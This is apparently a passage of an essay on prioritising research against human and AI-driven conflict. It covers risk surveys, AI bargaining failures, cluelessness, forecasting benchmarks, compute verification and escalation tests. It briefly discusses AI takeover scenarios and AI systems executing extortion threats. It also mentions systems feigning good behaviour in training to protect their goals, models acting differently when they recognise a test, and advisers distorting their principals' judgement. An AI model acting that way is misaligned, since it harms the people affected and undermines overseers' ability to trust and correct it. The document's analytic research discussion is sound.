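Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI turns a conflict between people into an existential catastrophe, and a research programme would avert 0.1% of that risk. Suppose the chance of a catastrophic conflict between AI systems is 0.5%, but a programme of the same cost would avert 0.5% of that risk. The human catastrophe has a badness of 1, and the badness of the AI conflict depends on the funder's values. The last column counts one human catastrophe as 100,000 units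 of harm.

| Conflict | Probability | Badness | Share averted | Expected harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between people | 5% | 1 | 0.1% | 5 |
| Between AI systems | 0.5% | 1 | 0.5% | 2.5 |
| Between AI systems | 0.5% | 2 | 0.5% | 5 |
| Between AI systems | 0.5% | 20 | 0.5% | 50 |

The two programmes are worth the same if the AI conflict is twice as bad as the human one. If it is 20 times as bad, the AI programme is worth ten times as much. But a tenfold error in the probability or the share averted would cancel that difference, and nobody knows either that precisely. The calculation is therefore more useful for identifying what two funders disagree about than for choosing between the programmes.

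All three factors must also describe the same event. AI has already helped the United States and Israel strike Iran faster, so the probability that it affects *some* war is 100%. But that war was not an existential catastrophe, so a funder who multiplied that 100% by the badness of extinction would greatly overestimate what the research is worth.

### Probability

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) comes closest of any survey to measuring the first factor for human conflict. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett wrote to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have caused it.

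One scenario was a war between people that would not have become a catastrophe without AI. The others were a takeover by one hostile system, a takeover by many systems that had learned to seek influence, a partial loss of human influence to systems that pursue easily measured goals, and deliberate misuse. The median estimate was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five, and 20% for "other scenarios".

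As a group, these researchers thought war about as likely a cause as any other on the list. But they disagreed widely, and for every scenario at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more. They also had little confidence in their own answers. The median respondent chose 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about fair dice).

These figures are the probability that war was to blame *if* AI caused a catastrophe. To get the probability of such a war, a funder can multiply them by the probability of a catastrophe. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leaders in existential-risk work asked attendees how likely human extinction or permanent disempowerment was before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the range was 5% to 95%. A tenth of 25% is 2.5%, which is not far from the invented 5%.

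Multiplying the two medians gives a weak basis for a budget. The two groups answered more than five years apart, the later question covered every cause, not only AI, and the product of two medians is not necessarily a median itself. The organisers also invited people who already worked on these risks, and one critic complained that most of them held similar views.

The 2020 survey's definition of war also leaves out part of the human-conflict rationale. It required the immediate cause of the catastrophe to be deliberate human action, such as the use of nuclear weapons. A flash war between automated defences, which nobody ordered, doesn't clearly fit that definition.

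There appears to be no published survey or forecast of the chance that failed bargaining between AI systems leads to an s-risk. Conflict between AI systems was not one of the five scenarios in the survey by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett. Some respondents may have had it in mind when they gave 20% to "other scenarios", but the published results are abbreviated and do not list their suggestions. The 2026 organisers did not ask for the probability of conflict between AI systems or of war.

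The people who work on the problem haven't filled the gap. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) assume in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* that the expected losses are large enough to be worth thinking about, and say they will not argue for this.

A funder could estimate the probability by splitting the chain of events into four steps: rival systems exist, they can commit themselves, their demands clash, and one of them does enormous harm. If each step has a one-in-two chance given the steps before it, the whole chain has a probability of about 6%. With a one-in-four chance at each step it is about 0.4%, and with one in ten it is 0.01%. Reasonable people could easily disagree that much about each step, which would make their estimates differ by a factor of more than 600.

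### Badness

Someone can count AI conflict as worse than extinction without having unusual views about suffering. Suppose a flourishing future is worth 100, an empty one is worth 0, and a future full of suffering is worth −100. Compared with the flourishing future, extinction loses 100 and the future full of suffering loses 200, which is a badness of 2 if extinction counts as 1. Anyone who thinks the worst future would be as bad as the best one would be good would reach this figure.

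Someone who gives suffering ten times as much weight as happiness would value the worst future at −1,000. That is 1,100 below the flourishing future, which makes the worst future 11 times as bad as extinction. To be 20 times as bad, it would have to be worth −1,900.

These figures apply only to AI conflicts that produce suffering on that scale. Others might destroy resources or kill everybody and then end. If nine out of ten catastrophic AI conflicts were no worse than extinction, the tenth would have to be at least 191 times as bad as extinction for the average to reach 20. People who use a high weight should say whether it applies to all catastrophic AI conflicts or only to those that produce extreme suffering, because it is easy to combine the probability of the whole category with the badness of its worst cases.

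A funder who mainly wants humanity to survive has much less reason to give AI conflict extra weight. If two AI systems fight after people are already extinct or powerless, the fight doesn't add to the loss this funder cares about. Clifton and colleagues say that preventing conflict would still be worthwhile after an unrecoverable alignment failure, because it could make outcomes worse than extinction less likely. Someone who thinks nothing is worse than extinction would see no value in that work. Clifton and colleagues accept that the case for their research seems stronger for people who prioritise s-risks.

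A funder who cares most about lives lost soon may give AI conflict a badness below 1. A nuclear war would kill people alive today, while the victims of an AI system's threats might be digital minds that don't exist yet and may not be able to suffer. This funder would also want to count many more human wars, because a war that killed 100 million people would be one of the worst events in history even if it made little difference to humanity's long-term future.

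A funder facing moral uncertainty has good reason to work out the answer under each weight separately and see how much of the budget changes, rather than average the weights. A funder split evenly between a badness of 1 and a badness of 20 would use an average of 10.5, which makes the AI programme about five times as valuable as the human one. But if somebody then suggested that the true figure might be 2,000, even a 10% credence in that suggestion would push the average above 200, so whoever proposed the largest number would in effect control the budget.

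### When technical work could prevent AI conflict

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* doesn't help estimate the third factor, because it covers what might go wrong and, by design, leaves out what might prevent it. Clifton and his co-authors examine this factor most carefully for AI conflict. They ask when technical work aimed specifically at conflict would make a difference, given that others are already working on alignment and on making AI more capable.

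They argue that two conditions must hold. The first is that advanced AI systems won't always avoid conflict that is costly by human standards. This could be because the systems themselves don't mind the cost, or because they become able to fight before they can settle (both possibilities are described in the previous section).

The second condition is that intent alignment either does not always prevent the conflict or is not the only way to prevent it. Otherwise, a funder who wanted peace between AI systems should pay for alignment research instead.

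Clifton and his co-authors distinguish endorsed from unendorsed conflict. A conflict is unendorsed if it results from a series of decisions that none of the AI systems' principals would approve of after suitable reflection. They admit that "suitable reflection" is vague. Only the principal's views at the time of deployment count, so a principal who supports the conflict when it happens may still not have endorsed it in this sense, for example if the AI system has distorted their judgement since deployment.

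The definition leaves out any conflict that one of the principals wants. Suppose a dictator tells an AI system to extort a neighbouring country, the neighbour's system refuses to pay, and the dictator's system carries out the threat. Most of the people affected would be horrified, but the system would have done what the dictator ordered. Better alignment would not have helped, and could have made the threat more effective.

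### Why aligned systems might still fight

An aligned system has a strong reason to check with its principal before it starts a war. So two aligned systems can end up in a conflict their principals don't endorse only if two things go wrong. First, the systems must lack an ability they need to cooperate, or misunderstand what their principals want from the negotiation. Second, consulting the principals must fail to correct the problem.

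Locked-in decisions are probably the most worrying way this could happen. For example, a company might build its negotiating system on a design that outsiders cannot inspect. Years later, the system might need to prove to a rival that it will keep a treaty, and neither it nor the company's directors could offer proof. The negotiation would then fail despite everyone's good intentions, because of an engineering choice that nobody thought of as a bargaining decision.

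Consultation could fail more directly when a demand is locked in. Suppose a system tells its principal that a rival is about to commit to taking 60% of some resource, and asks for permission to commit to 60% first. The principal has an hour to decide and says yes. Both sides turn out to have committed, and the principal now sees that approving the demand was a mistake but can no longer cancel it.

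Clifton and his co-authors also worry that AI advisers could unintentionally corrupt what their principals want. A system that always presents its owner's claims in the best light might, over several years, convince the owner that anything less than 60% is an insult. In another scenario, a catastrophe leaves the human overseers unable to intervene, and an aligned system acts on a mistaken idea of what they would have wanted. It could be wrong about how bad a particular conflict would be, or about how its principals would want to think through a difficult bargaining problem.

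These scenarios show that alignment may not be enough, but they don't show how often it would fall short. A capable, aligned adviser might warn its principal against irreversible commitments. But an AI system can be loyal and excellent at science while being poor at this unusual kind of strategic reasoning. The Center on Long-Term Risk has found that current models are poor at it.

### Why unaligned systems might still be peaceful

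Alignment may also be unnecessary for peace, because developers might make a system less inclined toward conflict even if they fail to make it do what they want. Clifton and his co-authors imagine two AI systems that guard vaults and report to human overseers. If the overseers keep whichever system earns the higher reward, they encourage spite, and they can predict this without knowing exactly what other goals the systems have. They could remove this pressure by not making the systems compete, even if neither system ever learned to report honestly.

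Human evolution is the other example. An observer of early humans might not have foreseen the particular things people would come to want. But the observer could have guessed, from how people competed and depended on each other, that they would sometimes want to help or harm one another.

The argument applies only to the early part of training. Once a system understands that it is in training and behaves well to protect its own goals, rewards may stop changing what it wants. Spite towards one training partner would do little damage unless it spread to other opponents. Clifton and his co-authors think spite is more likely to spread if several different training environments encourage it, because harming whatever an opponent wants is simpler to learn than a separate form of spite for each environment.

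Some of this research could perhaps wait. If people succeed in building aligned AI assistants, the assistants may do in weeks what would take human researchers years. Clifton and his co-authors therefore recommend giving low priority to questions that the assistants could answer later. But waiting won't help with decisions that people lock in before the assistants are good enough, or if dangerous, misaligned systems arrive first.

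They conclude that work on AI conflict deserves some AI safety funding, but allow that alignment research could still be a better use of the money. They do not estimate what share of conflicts the work would avert. A funder could reach the invented figure of 0.5% by multiplying three guesses: technical work could affect half of catastrophic AI conflicts, a workable solution exists for a fifth of those, and the programme adds five percentage points to the chance that somebody finds the solution and developers use it. No evidence supports any of these numbers, but they are easier to debate separately than as a single figure.

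### The same test for human conflict

The first condition clearly holds for people, since they have never reliably avoided war. The second is harder to apply, because when states fight, at least one government has usually decided to go to war.

A perfectly aligned AI system could make a war between people worse. *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* gives the example of people using one or more aligned AI systems to wage a war destructive enough to cause extinction. Clifton and his co-authors exclude cases like this from their analysis. They argue that if the only conflicts are ones that overseers endorse, the problem is to keep the overseers from wanting them, which is not a technical problem.

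A leader can deliberately take a state to war while preferring a settlement, because the other side has no way to guarantee it. In Fearon's model, a declining state attacks because its rival cannot commit to treating it well later. A way to verify and enforce the rival's promise could prevent that war without changing what either leader wants. It would not stop a leader who expects to gain personally from the fighting, or who hates the other side enough to accept losses to make it suffer.

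The technical part of the problem of conflict between people includes false alarms and automated escalation, which almost nobody wants, and deliberate wars that better information or firmer promises could have prevented. It is hard to say how large this part is.

The value of research also depends on whether anyone adopts it. A method that helps officials question a missile warning is useless if the air force won't install it, and a system for verifying limits on military AI needs at least two rival governments to let each other inspect their systems. Researchers outside government may never learn whether anyone used their work. Defence ministries also have their own reasons to pay for reliable early warning, so some of the work a charitable funder pays for might have happened anyway.

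Attendees of the 2026 meeting seem to see the bottleneck similarly. Each could pick up to three kinds of work that most needed much more money, and the most popular choices included policy and governance, advocacy, and relations between China and the United States. Technical AI safety research came tenth out of 14, chosen by 15%. The attendees were considering existential risk as a whole, so their answers are only indirect evidence about preventing war.

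Research on AI conflict has an adoption problem too. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, safe Pareto improvements are unusually robust but "aren't guaranteed to be adopted in practice". But only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, and a training change that makes a system less spiteful needs the consent of only the company that builds it. If this makes adoption easier, it is a reason to expect research to avert a larger share of AI conflict than of conflict between people.

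The invented 0.1% for human conflict comes from three assumptions: leaders would avoid a quarter of AI-worsened wars if they had better information or promises they could trust, technical tools could supply what was missing in a fifth of those cases, and the programme adds two percentage points to the chance that governments use the tools. A quarter of a fifth of 2% is 0.1%. A funder with good contacts in a defence ministry could reasonably use a much higher number for the last assumption.

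### The objection from cluelessness

All of this assumes that the funder can at least tell whether the research does more good than harm. Some philosophers doubt that anybody can know this about effects on the distant future, including two of the main researchers on AI conflict, Clifton and DiGiovanni. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin et al. 2025), which both co-wrote, argues that people who judge actions by all of their consequences should often consider themselves clueless about which action is best.

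In a simplified version of an example from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, a donor chooses between a charity that provides mosquito nets and one that grants wishes to critically ill children. The nets do 10 units of good for a child now, and the wish does 1. The future is worth −100 if humanity runs out of resources and 50 if it does not. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor pays for the wish. If the donor pays for nets, it could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, because saving lives may change population growth in ways that nobody can predict.

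The wish has an expected value of 1 − 30 + 35, which is 6. The nets have an expected value of 15 if the chance of running out is 30%, and −60 if it is 80%. The donor has no good reason to pick any single probability between 30% and 80%. Kollin et al. would therefore represent the donor's beliefs by the whole set of probabilities, and call one option better only if no probability in the set makes it worse. Here neither option is better, because the nets have the higher expected value when the chance is below 36% and the wish does when it is above.

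The same thing happens to the three-factor estimate if the share averted could be negative. Suppose research on AI bargaining might avert 0.5% of the risk, but might also add 0.5% by helping AI systems make more effective threats. With a badness of 20, the programme's value is anywhere from −50 to 50, a range that includes the human-conflict programme's value of 5. Giving suffering more weight no longer helps the case for AI conflict work, because a badness of 200 only widens the range to between −500 and 500.

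The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue that the far future should guide many of our decisions, don't think the uncertainty is this severe. They doubt that any reasonable set of beliefs includes one in which spending $100 on AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives in expectation. Others point to lock-in events, such as extinction, after which the future becomes much more predictable.

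Kollin and colleagues find this overconfident. They argue that even if we know extinction would be bad, we may not know whether our efforts make it more or less likely. One of their examples, which is close to the human-conflict rationale, is that cutting nuclear arsenals might weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely. They add that we know we have failed to think of many possibilities, and have no principled way to decide how much probability to set aside for them.

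They propose instead to base decisions on the effects we are not clueless about and bracket the rest. In the charity example, the donor would set aside the effects on future generations, compare 10 with 1, and buy the nets. They think this generally favours work that helps people in the near term.

Bracketing also weakens the human-conflict rationale, because the argument from existential catastrophe depends on the distant future as much as the argument from s-risks does. A funder who brackets would have to drop most of both arguments and would be left with the benefit to people alive now who might otherwise die in a war. That benefit is serious, but the funder would have to compare it with the benefit of buying mosquito nets, and would need some confidence that the research makes war less likely. The nuclear example suggests that we can be clueless about this even over a few years.

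Bracketing has its own problems. It can rank three options in a circle, so that each is better than the next and the last is better than the first, though Kollin and his co-authors argue that this need not lead anyone to make foolish sequences of choices. Its results also depend on how one divides up the effects. Dividing them by person makes moral sense but may leave the funder clueless again, while dividing them by region of space and time gives clearer answers but has no obvious moral justification. Bracketing also doesn't yet have a satisfactory account of when to look for information that would change what we are clueless about, which is a large gap for a research funder because most of its money pays for finding things out.

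### Replies to the objection

In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for critiques of cluelessness. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that it drew 76 essays and that the judges (Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni) did not significantly change their minds. This is weak evidence against the critics, because DiGiovanni had written the argument the essays criticized.

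In his winning essay, Elliott Thornley accepts imprecise probabilities but tries to get some guidance from them. He would rule out actions that are not best under any probability in the set, then choose an action that is uniquely best under at least one. Clifton replied that this is very weak support for an action. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be the best choice under one set of assumptions and a terrible one under another, where it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause.

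Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, argued that preferences should come in degrees. One of his suggestions is to divide the difference between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths. In the charity example, the nets have a midpoint of −22.5 and a half-width of 37.5, while the wish is exactly 6, so its half-width is 0. The result is 28.5 divided by 37.5, or 0.76 in favour of the wish, which is the opposite of what bracketing recommends.

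This rule at least lets a funder compare programmes whose ranges overlap. The AI-conflict programme's range of −50 to 50 has a midpoint of 0, so the human-conflict programme's 5 is preferred by 0.1, a slight preference. Clifton's main objection is that the ends of the ranges are themselves hopelessly vague. If the AI-conflict programme's range were −30 to 50, for example, its midpoint would be 10 and it would be preferred instead.

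A funder might instead spread credence over several moral views, hoping that at least one of them gives an answer. But if no two actions are comparable under one view, they may also be incomparable when the views are combined. *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (DiGiovanni, 2025) adapts bracketing to this problem, so that a person who takes such a view seriously can still have reasons to act.

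The Center on Long-Term Risk now looks for interventions that seem positive even after it accounts for deep uncertainty about the long-term future, which helps explain its interest in safe Pareto improvements. Because every party gains from them whatever its original strategy was, a funder has to guess less about how the bargaining would have gone. But two AI systems could both gain from a deal that is terrible for everyone else, and a funder would still have to estimate how likely that is.

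## Choosing research to prevent conflict between people

A project can prevent conflict between people only if it weakens some cause of war or racing and someone with power uses the result. The main candidates are forecasting tools, ways to verify agreements, escalation tests and cyberdefence. Most of this work isn't cooperative AI in the narrow sense. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika also looked mainly to neighbouring research areas for ways to prevent war.

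### Forecasts for leaders

Two governments can fail to reach a deal because they disagree about who would win a war, or because one misjudges what the other will do next. Better forecasts could reduce both problems. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed forecasting tools that would give probabilities for geopolitical events over the coming months or years. Researchers could test these tools on pivotal historical events, using only data from before each event. Hendrycks and colleagues also proposed advisory systems that would show a leader past cases similar to the current one and base rates (how often events of a given kind happen).

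A year later, Hendrycks and a co-author judged this work "fairly outside the capabilities of current models". They hoped it would also slow races between developers, who may rush out a system if they wrongly believe a rival is further ahead.

Their judgement about capability is now out of date. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5, and 0.081 for superforecasters. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*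 put the gap at 0.017, or about one year of progress.

The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for current news and combines forecasts from several models. In September, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

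Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes how much this proves, because the human scores on ForecastBench date from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their answers. Good Judgment has an interest in the dispute because it sells superforecasts, but the institute concedes that its comparison with 2024 grows less reliable over time and plans a new human round. Claims of parity from before 2026 were weaker. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported matching superforecasters on ForecastBench but called the benchmark relatively easy. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns against relying on claims based on already resolved questions, because a system may come across the answers in what it reads. Professional forecasters beat the bots in all four quarterly contests it lists, which ended in mid-2025, and their lead grew from about 11 points to 20.

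Another worry is that AI forecasters may be copying market prices. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were given, and that none clearly beat it after allowing for the number of tests. The superforecasters did not clearly beat it either, so the result is partly a criticism of the benchmark. But copying matters for a government, because a crisis that depends on secret intelligence will often have no market price to copy.

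There is less evidence about conflict itself. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested models on the first days of the 2026 war with Iran, which began after the models' training data ended. They chose 11 moments, gave the models only news from before each one, and asked 42 questions whose answers they could later check. The models reasoned well about economic pressure and logistics but were less reliable about political signals and unstable leadership, the things a government trying to avoid a war most needs to understand. Early on, the models also predicted that the fighting would soon be contained.

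Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, asked two older models whether deaths from conflict in 22 countries would rise more than 30% above their recent level within 30 days. Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in all 210 test cases from the countries with the least news coverage relative to their violence. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from the countries with the most coverage, missing all five escalations that occurred, including Israel's in October 2023. A simple statistical model did better overall. The comparison favored that model because it got recent casualty figures, while the language models got only a country's name and a date. But when Nemkova gave the language models three months of event counts, their overall scores fell. I take this as a warning against asking a chatbot on its own about a war, and as weak evidence about the best systems of 2026, which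 search for news and combine several models.

Leaders also need conditional forecasts, such as what a rival will do *if* the army mobilises, which these contests rarely test. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and experts there think AI systems still trail the top superforecasters.

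Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Countries that mobilise may often be attacked because they tend to mobilise when an attack is already likely. To advise the president, a system must separate that pattern from the effect of mobilising. The institute is studying this with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens. This is a clever way to get data, but nobody knows how well the results will apply to real governments.

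The first customers of AI forecasting companies have mostly been hedge funds. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that Mantic, a British forecasting company, has also worked for the British government. These tools could prevent wars only if foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and military staffs adopted them.

Poor calibration is easy to detect on ordinary questions, because events that a system rates at 70% should happen about 70% of the time. Wars between great powers are too rare for this check. If each crisis had a 1% chance of becoming a war, a hundred crises would pass without a war 37% of the time. If the chance were 3%, that would still happen 5% of the time. A government could therefore use a system for decades without learning whether the system's estimate was three times too low.

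### When a forecast makes war more likely

A good forecast can cause a war if only one side has it. Countries A and B might both expect even odds until A privately buys a tool that estimates its chance of winning at 80%. They are then in the same position as in the earlier example of hidden information, where the stake was worth 100, each side would lose 10 in a war regardless of who won, and no split satisfied both.

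This happens even if the forecast is correct. If B saw the forecast and believed it, B would concede up to 90. But A may be unable to prove the forecast is correct without revealing its war plans, as Japan was in 1904. A forecast that both sides can inspect is therefore more useful for peace than a more accurate one that only one army can see, although a shared system would have to work without either side's secrets.

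Overconfidence adds to the danger. If A's true chance of winning is 70% but its tool reports 90%, A will value war at 80 instead of 60 and turn down a settlement of 75. Such overconfidence is realistic. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Nel in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 prediction-market questions and mostly did worse than predicting the base rate.

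One model may also base its advice on another model's forecast. Chupilkin (2025), in *The Prompt War*, asked a model whether to intervene militarily in 640 invented situations, running each one 100 times. High domestic support and a high probability of success most strongly predicted that it would choose to intervene. If a forecasting model overestimates the chance of success, an AI adviser could therefore recommend that a leader attack. Hendrycks and colleagues warned in 2021 that a forecasting tool must present its data in a way that does not encourage risk-taking.

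They also warned about over-reliance. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) explains that this is hard to fix because leaders have almost no data on how a warning system performs in a real nuclear crisis, and years of good performance in peacetime may lull them into trusting it. Its historical example is VRYAN, a Soviet effort in the 1980s that relied partly on a computer model to detect preparations for an American surprise attack. Soviet intelligence officers abroad had orders to look for signs of such preparations, and they reported signs even when they did not believe them.

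Training may help people use AI appropriately. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared West Point cadets with the general public in a target-identification exercise, in which people received help from either an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets seemed more likely to use AI appropriately, though the study could not prove that their training was the cause.

### Verifying limits on AI development

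Verification addresses the commitment problem. In the earlier example of a declining state, A expected 150 from attacking at once, at most 130 from peace, and up to 160 from peace if power shifted more slowly. Suppose A thinks an agreement to slow the shift will hold with probability p, and that it will get 130 otherwise. Peace is then worth up to 130 + 30p, so it can be worth more than attacking only if p is above two-thirds.

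So verification doesn't have to be perfect. In this example, it only has to convince A that the odds of compliance are better than two to one, and B benefits from convincing A because otherwise A attacks. A must also learn of any breach while it can still respond, before B has become much stronger.

Governments would most likely verify computing hardware first, because advanced chips are physical objects that few companies can make. Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, describes a system for checking large training runs in three parts:

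- Each chip occasionally records a snapshot of the model it is training, in a form that an inspector can later retrieve.
- The developer keeps records of the training run, so that it can show how the recorded model came about and an inspector can check them by repeating parts of the run.
- Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so that nobody can build up a large secret stock.

Developers will not want inspectors to take copies of their models. A chip can instead record a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the model that reveals nothing useful about it but changes if the model is altered. Inspectors can then compare the fingerprint with the developer's records at a secure site. Other proposals would build limits into the chips, for example by making them stop working without a regularly renewed licence. Satellite images and electricity records could help locate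 large data centres.

I think the weakest step is showing that no undeclared chips exist. Suppose a country uses 1% of its declared chips for a forbidden training run. An inspector who checks 300 declared chips at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one used in the run. If the run uses only undeclared chips, the inspector has no chance of finding one this way. Many advanced chips were sold before tracking existed, and smugglers can move new ones. A very large data centre is hard to hide because of its power use, but a developer might spread a run across several smaller sites. As algorithms improve, a dangerous run needs fewer chips and becomes easier to hide.

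A determined government could also tamper with the chips it possesses. And limits on training wouldn't stop a country from running existing models on a larger scale, which might give it a military advantage.

By late 2026 researchers had designs and prototypes for parts of such a system, but no rival governments were using a complete one on each other's AI. The Chinese and American announcements of September set no limit that anyone could verify. At least two rival governments, the chip makers and the data centre owners would have to take part for the system to be adopted. Before then, a funder could test the method by paying one team to hide a forbidden run in a test facility and another to find it. If the second team regularly misses the run, the method isn't ready to support a treaty.

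### Escalation tests for models that advise governments

An escalation test checks for advice that pushes a leader towards war without good reason. The war games described earlier mostly measured what models choose or recommend, not how much their advice would change a human decision.

A more useful test would give officials the same crisis and randomly assign them no advice, advice from a human analyst or advice from a model. Suppose 10% of officials escalate without advice and 20% do so after consulting the model. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 200 people in each group, or 600 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few ministries will lend that many senior officials, so researchers could use cadets, reservists and retired diplomats for the main trial, then check the results on a small group of serving officials.

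The same test should vary details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the wording or the language, and details that should, such as new evidence that a missile warning is false. It needs both because a model that always gave the same answer would be consistent but not useful. Chupilkin's method suits this because it varies several features of a situation at once and estimates how much each one affects the recommendation. Earlier experiments suggest adding deadlines, which seemed to make one model far more aggressive, and the option to make a conditional offer, which some multiple-choice tests left out.

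Models' training data may include accounts of past crises and of the tests themselves. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by using events that happened after the models were trained and giving them only the news available at each moment. Researchers could write new scenarios in the same way whenever a new model comes out. Some models may still recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes as a growing problem for safety testing.

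A defence ministry could require a supplier's model to pass the test before signing a contract and again after every update. If a model fails, the ministry could still let it summarise documents but not suggest responses. Developers could use the failures in training, as long as the testers keep some scenarios secret. Otherwise, a developer could train a model to pass the test without improving its advice.

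Ministries won't buy an AI adviser they think is merely timid, so a credible test must also penalise a model for missing a real attack or recommending concessions that invite another demand.

This work is at an early stage, and the largest tests so far cover models without the people who use them. It would clearly be failing if models scored better but the officials using them escalated just as often, or if ministries kept buying models that fail the tests.

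### Cyberdefence

Better cyberdefence makes a surprise attack less rewarding. In the earlier example of a first-strike advantage, A needed at least 65 to stay at peace and B would concede at most 60. If part of A's advantage came from disabling B's networks, and better defences cut A's chance of winning with a first strike from 0.75 to 0.65, A would accept anything above 55, so the two could settle.

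Defensive tools also make intrusions less ambiguous. A government that can quickly find an intruder and see what it has touched has less reason to assume the worst. Hendrycks and his co-author argued in 2022 that such tools would reduce the incentive for cyberwarfare. They favoured detectors over automated tools that break into systems to test them, because attackers can also use tools that break in.

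Fixing software flaws is now a bigger problem than finding them. Casper and Mindermann report that new AI capabilities abruptly increased the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Suppose a team used to find and fix 100 flaws a month and now learns of 1,100. Unless it fixes them faster, its backlog grows by 1,000 a month. An attacker with a similar model can find the same flaws. Casper and Mindermann therefore prioritise tools that favour defenders and faster patching, including in critical infrastructure.

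Power companies, hospitals, armed forces and the people who maintain widely used software would have to adopt these tools. Funders can detect failure more easily here than in the other projects by measuring how long known flaws go unfixed and how often test intrusions succeed, but these measurements would not show whether war had become less likely. Strong defences might even encourage a government to attack if it thinks retaliation would do it little harm, so a funder should prefer tools that many countries can use.

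### AI mediators

An AI mediator might help parties who misjudge what the other side would accept. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested a mediator called the Habermas Machine. People in Britain gave their opinions on public policy in small groups. A language model drafted statements for each group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system chose the statement with the broadest predicted support, then revised it after members criticized it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together. This is encouraging for citizens' deliberation, but an armed crisis is very different. The participants had little reason to lie about their opinions, and nobody had to carry out the agreed statement. Governments hide how much they would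 concede, so a mediator that took their stated positions at face value would reward exaggeration. Foreign ministries or the United Nations would also have to trust whoever built the system. A sensible next step would be to test a mediator in a mock negotiation between retired diplomats with secret instructions, and to count it as a failure if they sign agreements that they then have reason to break.

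### A grant with a two-year horizon

Suppose a funder has $2 million for one project and wants the result in use within two years. The numbers below are invented. The second column shows the relative harm each project would avert if its intended users adopted it, and the third shows the chance that the grant leads to that adoption.

| Project | Harm averted if adopted | Chance that the grant causes adoption | Expected harm averted |
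|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation tests | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Verification | 1,000 | 0.2% | 2 |
| Cyberdefence | 200 | 1% | 2 |
| Forecasting | 300 | 0.5% | 1.5 |

A charity that funds work on forecasting accuracy is unlikely to make much difference because others already pay for it. Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang won the Metaculus Cup with a system that took him less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars, beating four startups that had raised a combined total of more than $15 million. A charity would do better to fund tests of conditional forecasts, though ministries might take longer than two years to act on them. Companies and governments also have their own reasons to buy cyberdefence.

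The figure for verification comes from a 10% chance that the United States and China agree within two years on a limit that needs checking, a 20% chance that they would use this kind of tool, and a 10% chance that the grant makes the difference. Verification would be worth more than escalation tests if the funder thought the chance of an agreement was above 25%. The choice therefore depends mainly on a political forecast, but also on the deadline, because a funder who could wait ten years would have much more reason to choose verification.

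Based on these guesses, I would choose escalation tests but fund them in stages. The funder could spend $300,000 in the first six months on a pilot with cadets and on finding a ministry or government AI institute willing to say in writing how it would use the results. If none agreed, the 5% guess would be much too optimistic, and the funder should put the remaining $1.7 million into verification prototypes.

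### Diplomacy as the bottleneck

Many people would say that these projects miss the real obstacle, because leaders often ignore good advice and rivals can fail to sign an agreement they know how to verify. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with a forecasting company, suggests that the real challenge may be working out how to use forecasts, not making them accurate. Astral Codex Ten adds that politicians are hard to convince. Casper and Mindermann say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledged that technical fixes have limits and that policy work would be integral to safety. On this view, the $2 million should pay for diplomats, inspectors and regular meetings between rival militaries.

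I think this is right about forecasting, where accuracy has improved much faster than governments' use of forecasts. It is less convincing about verification, because diplomats can't safely rely on a promise that nobody can check. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and underwater. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on the inspections needed to tell small explosions from earthquakes. An international group of scientists began work on a shared seismic monitoring network in 1976, and the comprehensive test ban of 1996 drew on that work.

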